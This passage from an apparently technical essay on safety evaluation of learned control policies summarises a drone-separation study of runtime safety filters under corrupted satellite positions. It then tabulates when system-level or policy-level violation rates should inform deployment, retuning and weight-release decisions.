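The filter has at worst failed to help so far, but Zongo and Wei (2026) found one that could do harm in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They simulated about 65 small delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. A learned policy told each drone to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. The policy had trained with accurate satellite positions, and the tests corrupted those positions to hide danger.

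The action filter assumed the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions and speeds. It then checked a barrier function for each possible action. For two drones flying straight at each other at distance d and closing speed c, the function simplifies to

h = (d² − 100²) − α · d · c

The weight α, in seconds, determines how strongly the filter reacts to closing speed. When the drones are 300 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, h is 74,000 with α = 1 and −40,000 with α = 20. The filter with α = 20 therefore treats the drones as already unsafe, although they would take ten seconds to come within 100 metres of each other.

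In the main comparison, the action filter did not measurably reduce near collisions, and increasing α made its results worse. Zongo and Wei write that at α = 20 the drones did worse than without a filter, although in one figure caption they write only that near collisions approached the unfiltered level. Assuming larger position errors didn't help either. At the most cautious setting, the filter overrode nearly every action when the signals were good, without making the drones safer.

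Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter looking one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer time. An override partway through a sequence can keep it from resolving the conflict. The filter also assumes that only its own drone changes speed, while in the simulation the other drone is adjusting too. The problem was the safety condition itself, since an action that met it was almost always available.

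They also tried correcting the policy's observations instead of its actions, giving it the worst-case positions and speeds and letting it choose its own response. At a moderate setting, this lowered near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. With accurate signals, however, it raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. Chance could explain this difference, which is 2 versus 8 events in 100 episodes, but it is a reason to test such a filter under good conditions as well as bad ones.

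This method complicates attribution because the policy's raw action and the executed action are identical, so a log that only compares actions would show no interventions. The evaluator has to log both the original and corrected observations and run the policy on each to see which action it outputs.

Zongo and Wei do not conclude that action filters are useless. Theirs was hand-designed, limited to three actions and added to a policy that had never trained with it. They point out that an action filter can offer a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. For the residual-risk calculation, their results mean that a third quantity belongs in the sum:

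violations = unsafe attempts that the filter misses + violations that the filter causes

The second term corresponds to the broken pairs in a paired comparison. A careful policy doesn't eliminate it, and an overcautious filter can increase it.

### Which figure a decision needs

| Decision | System figure | Policy figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an unchanged robot in service | Yes | No, if the record is long enough | The tested combination is the one in use |
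| Choose between two complete robots | Yes | No, if both records are long enough | The buyer gets the filter too |
| Move the policy to a new robot | For the old robot only | Yes | The layers and their limits may differ |
| Relax, retune or replace the filter | For the old filter only | Yes | The miss rate will change |
| Release the model weights | No | Yes | Users may run the policy without the filter |
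| Expand from a short trial to a large fleet | Yes | Yes | Violations are too rare to measure in the trial |
| Choose between two policies for one filter | Yes | Yes | Their clean scores may look the same |

An engineer who knows how often the policy attempts unsafe actions can estimate the effect of changing the filter in advance. If a less restrictive filter misses 5% of unsafe attempts instead of 1%, the expected number of violations per 1,000 episodes rises from 0.1 to 0.5 with the careful policy and from 2 to 10 with the careless one. The new filter will also change which states the robot visits, so a paired test is still necessary.

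For a new robot, the evaluator should measure both the policy's risk and its task performance with that robot's own controller and limits.

The case for measuring the policy alone is clearest when its weights are released, because anyone who downloads them can run the policy on a different arm, with another filter or none. The developer's record of violations with its own filter on doesn't cover these uses. An unfiltered violation rate, reported with the robot, controller and tasks, at least helps users estimate how many violations their own protective layers will have to prevent.
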